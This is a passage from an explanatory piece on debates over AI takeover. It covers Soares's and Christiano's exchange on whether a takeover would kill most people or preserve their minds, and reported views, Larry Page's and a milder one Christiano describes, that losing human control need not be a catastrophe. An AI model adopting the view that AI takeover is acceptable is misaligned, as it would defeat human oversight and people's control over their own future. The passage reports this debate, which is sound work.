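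The death toll still matters for what researchers tell the public. One commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If the chance of death is closer to half, the commenter said, it would be misleading to tell people that a takeover means almost certain death, much like climate activists claiming that one missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he had misled anyone. In the later exchange with Christiano, however, he was somewhat persuaded that it could be misleading not to mention that an AI might store people's minds and run them later, and he considered adding a footnote.

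Some people would not consider the loss of human control a catastrophe. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an account of an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best winning. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the lives of people today and the long-term future both matter, and that holding off on superintelligence is better for both.

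Christiano describes a milder version of Page's view. It holds that the universe would be better if people's values shaped it, but that people shouldn't do whatever it takes to ensure this, or keep AI systems as slaves, because they wouldn't want to be treated that way themselves. He still thinks that letting AI take over would be irreversible and probably a mistake, even if billions of people didn't die.
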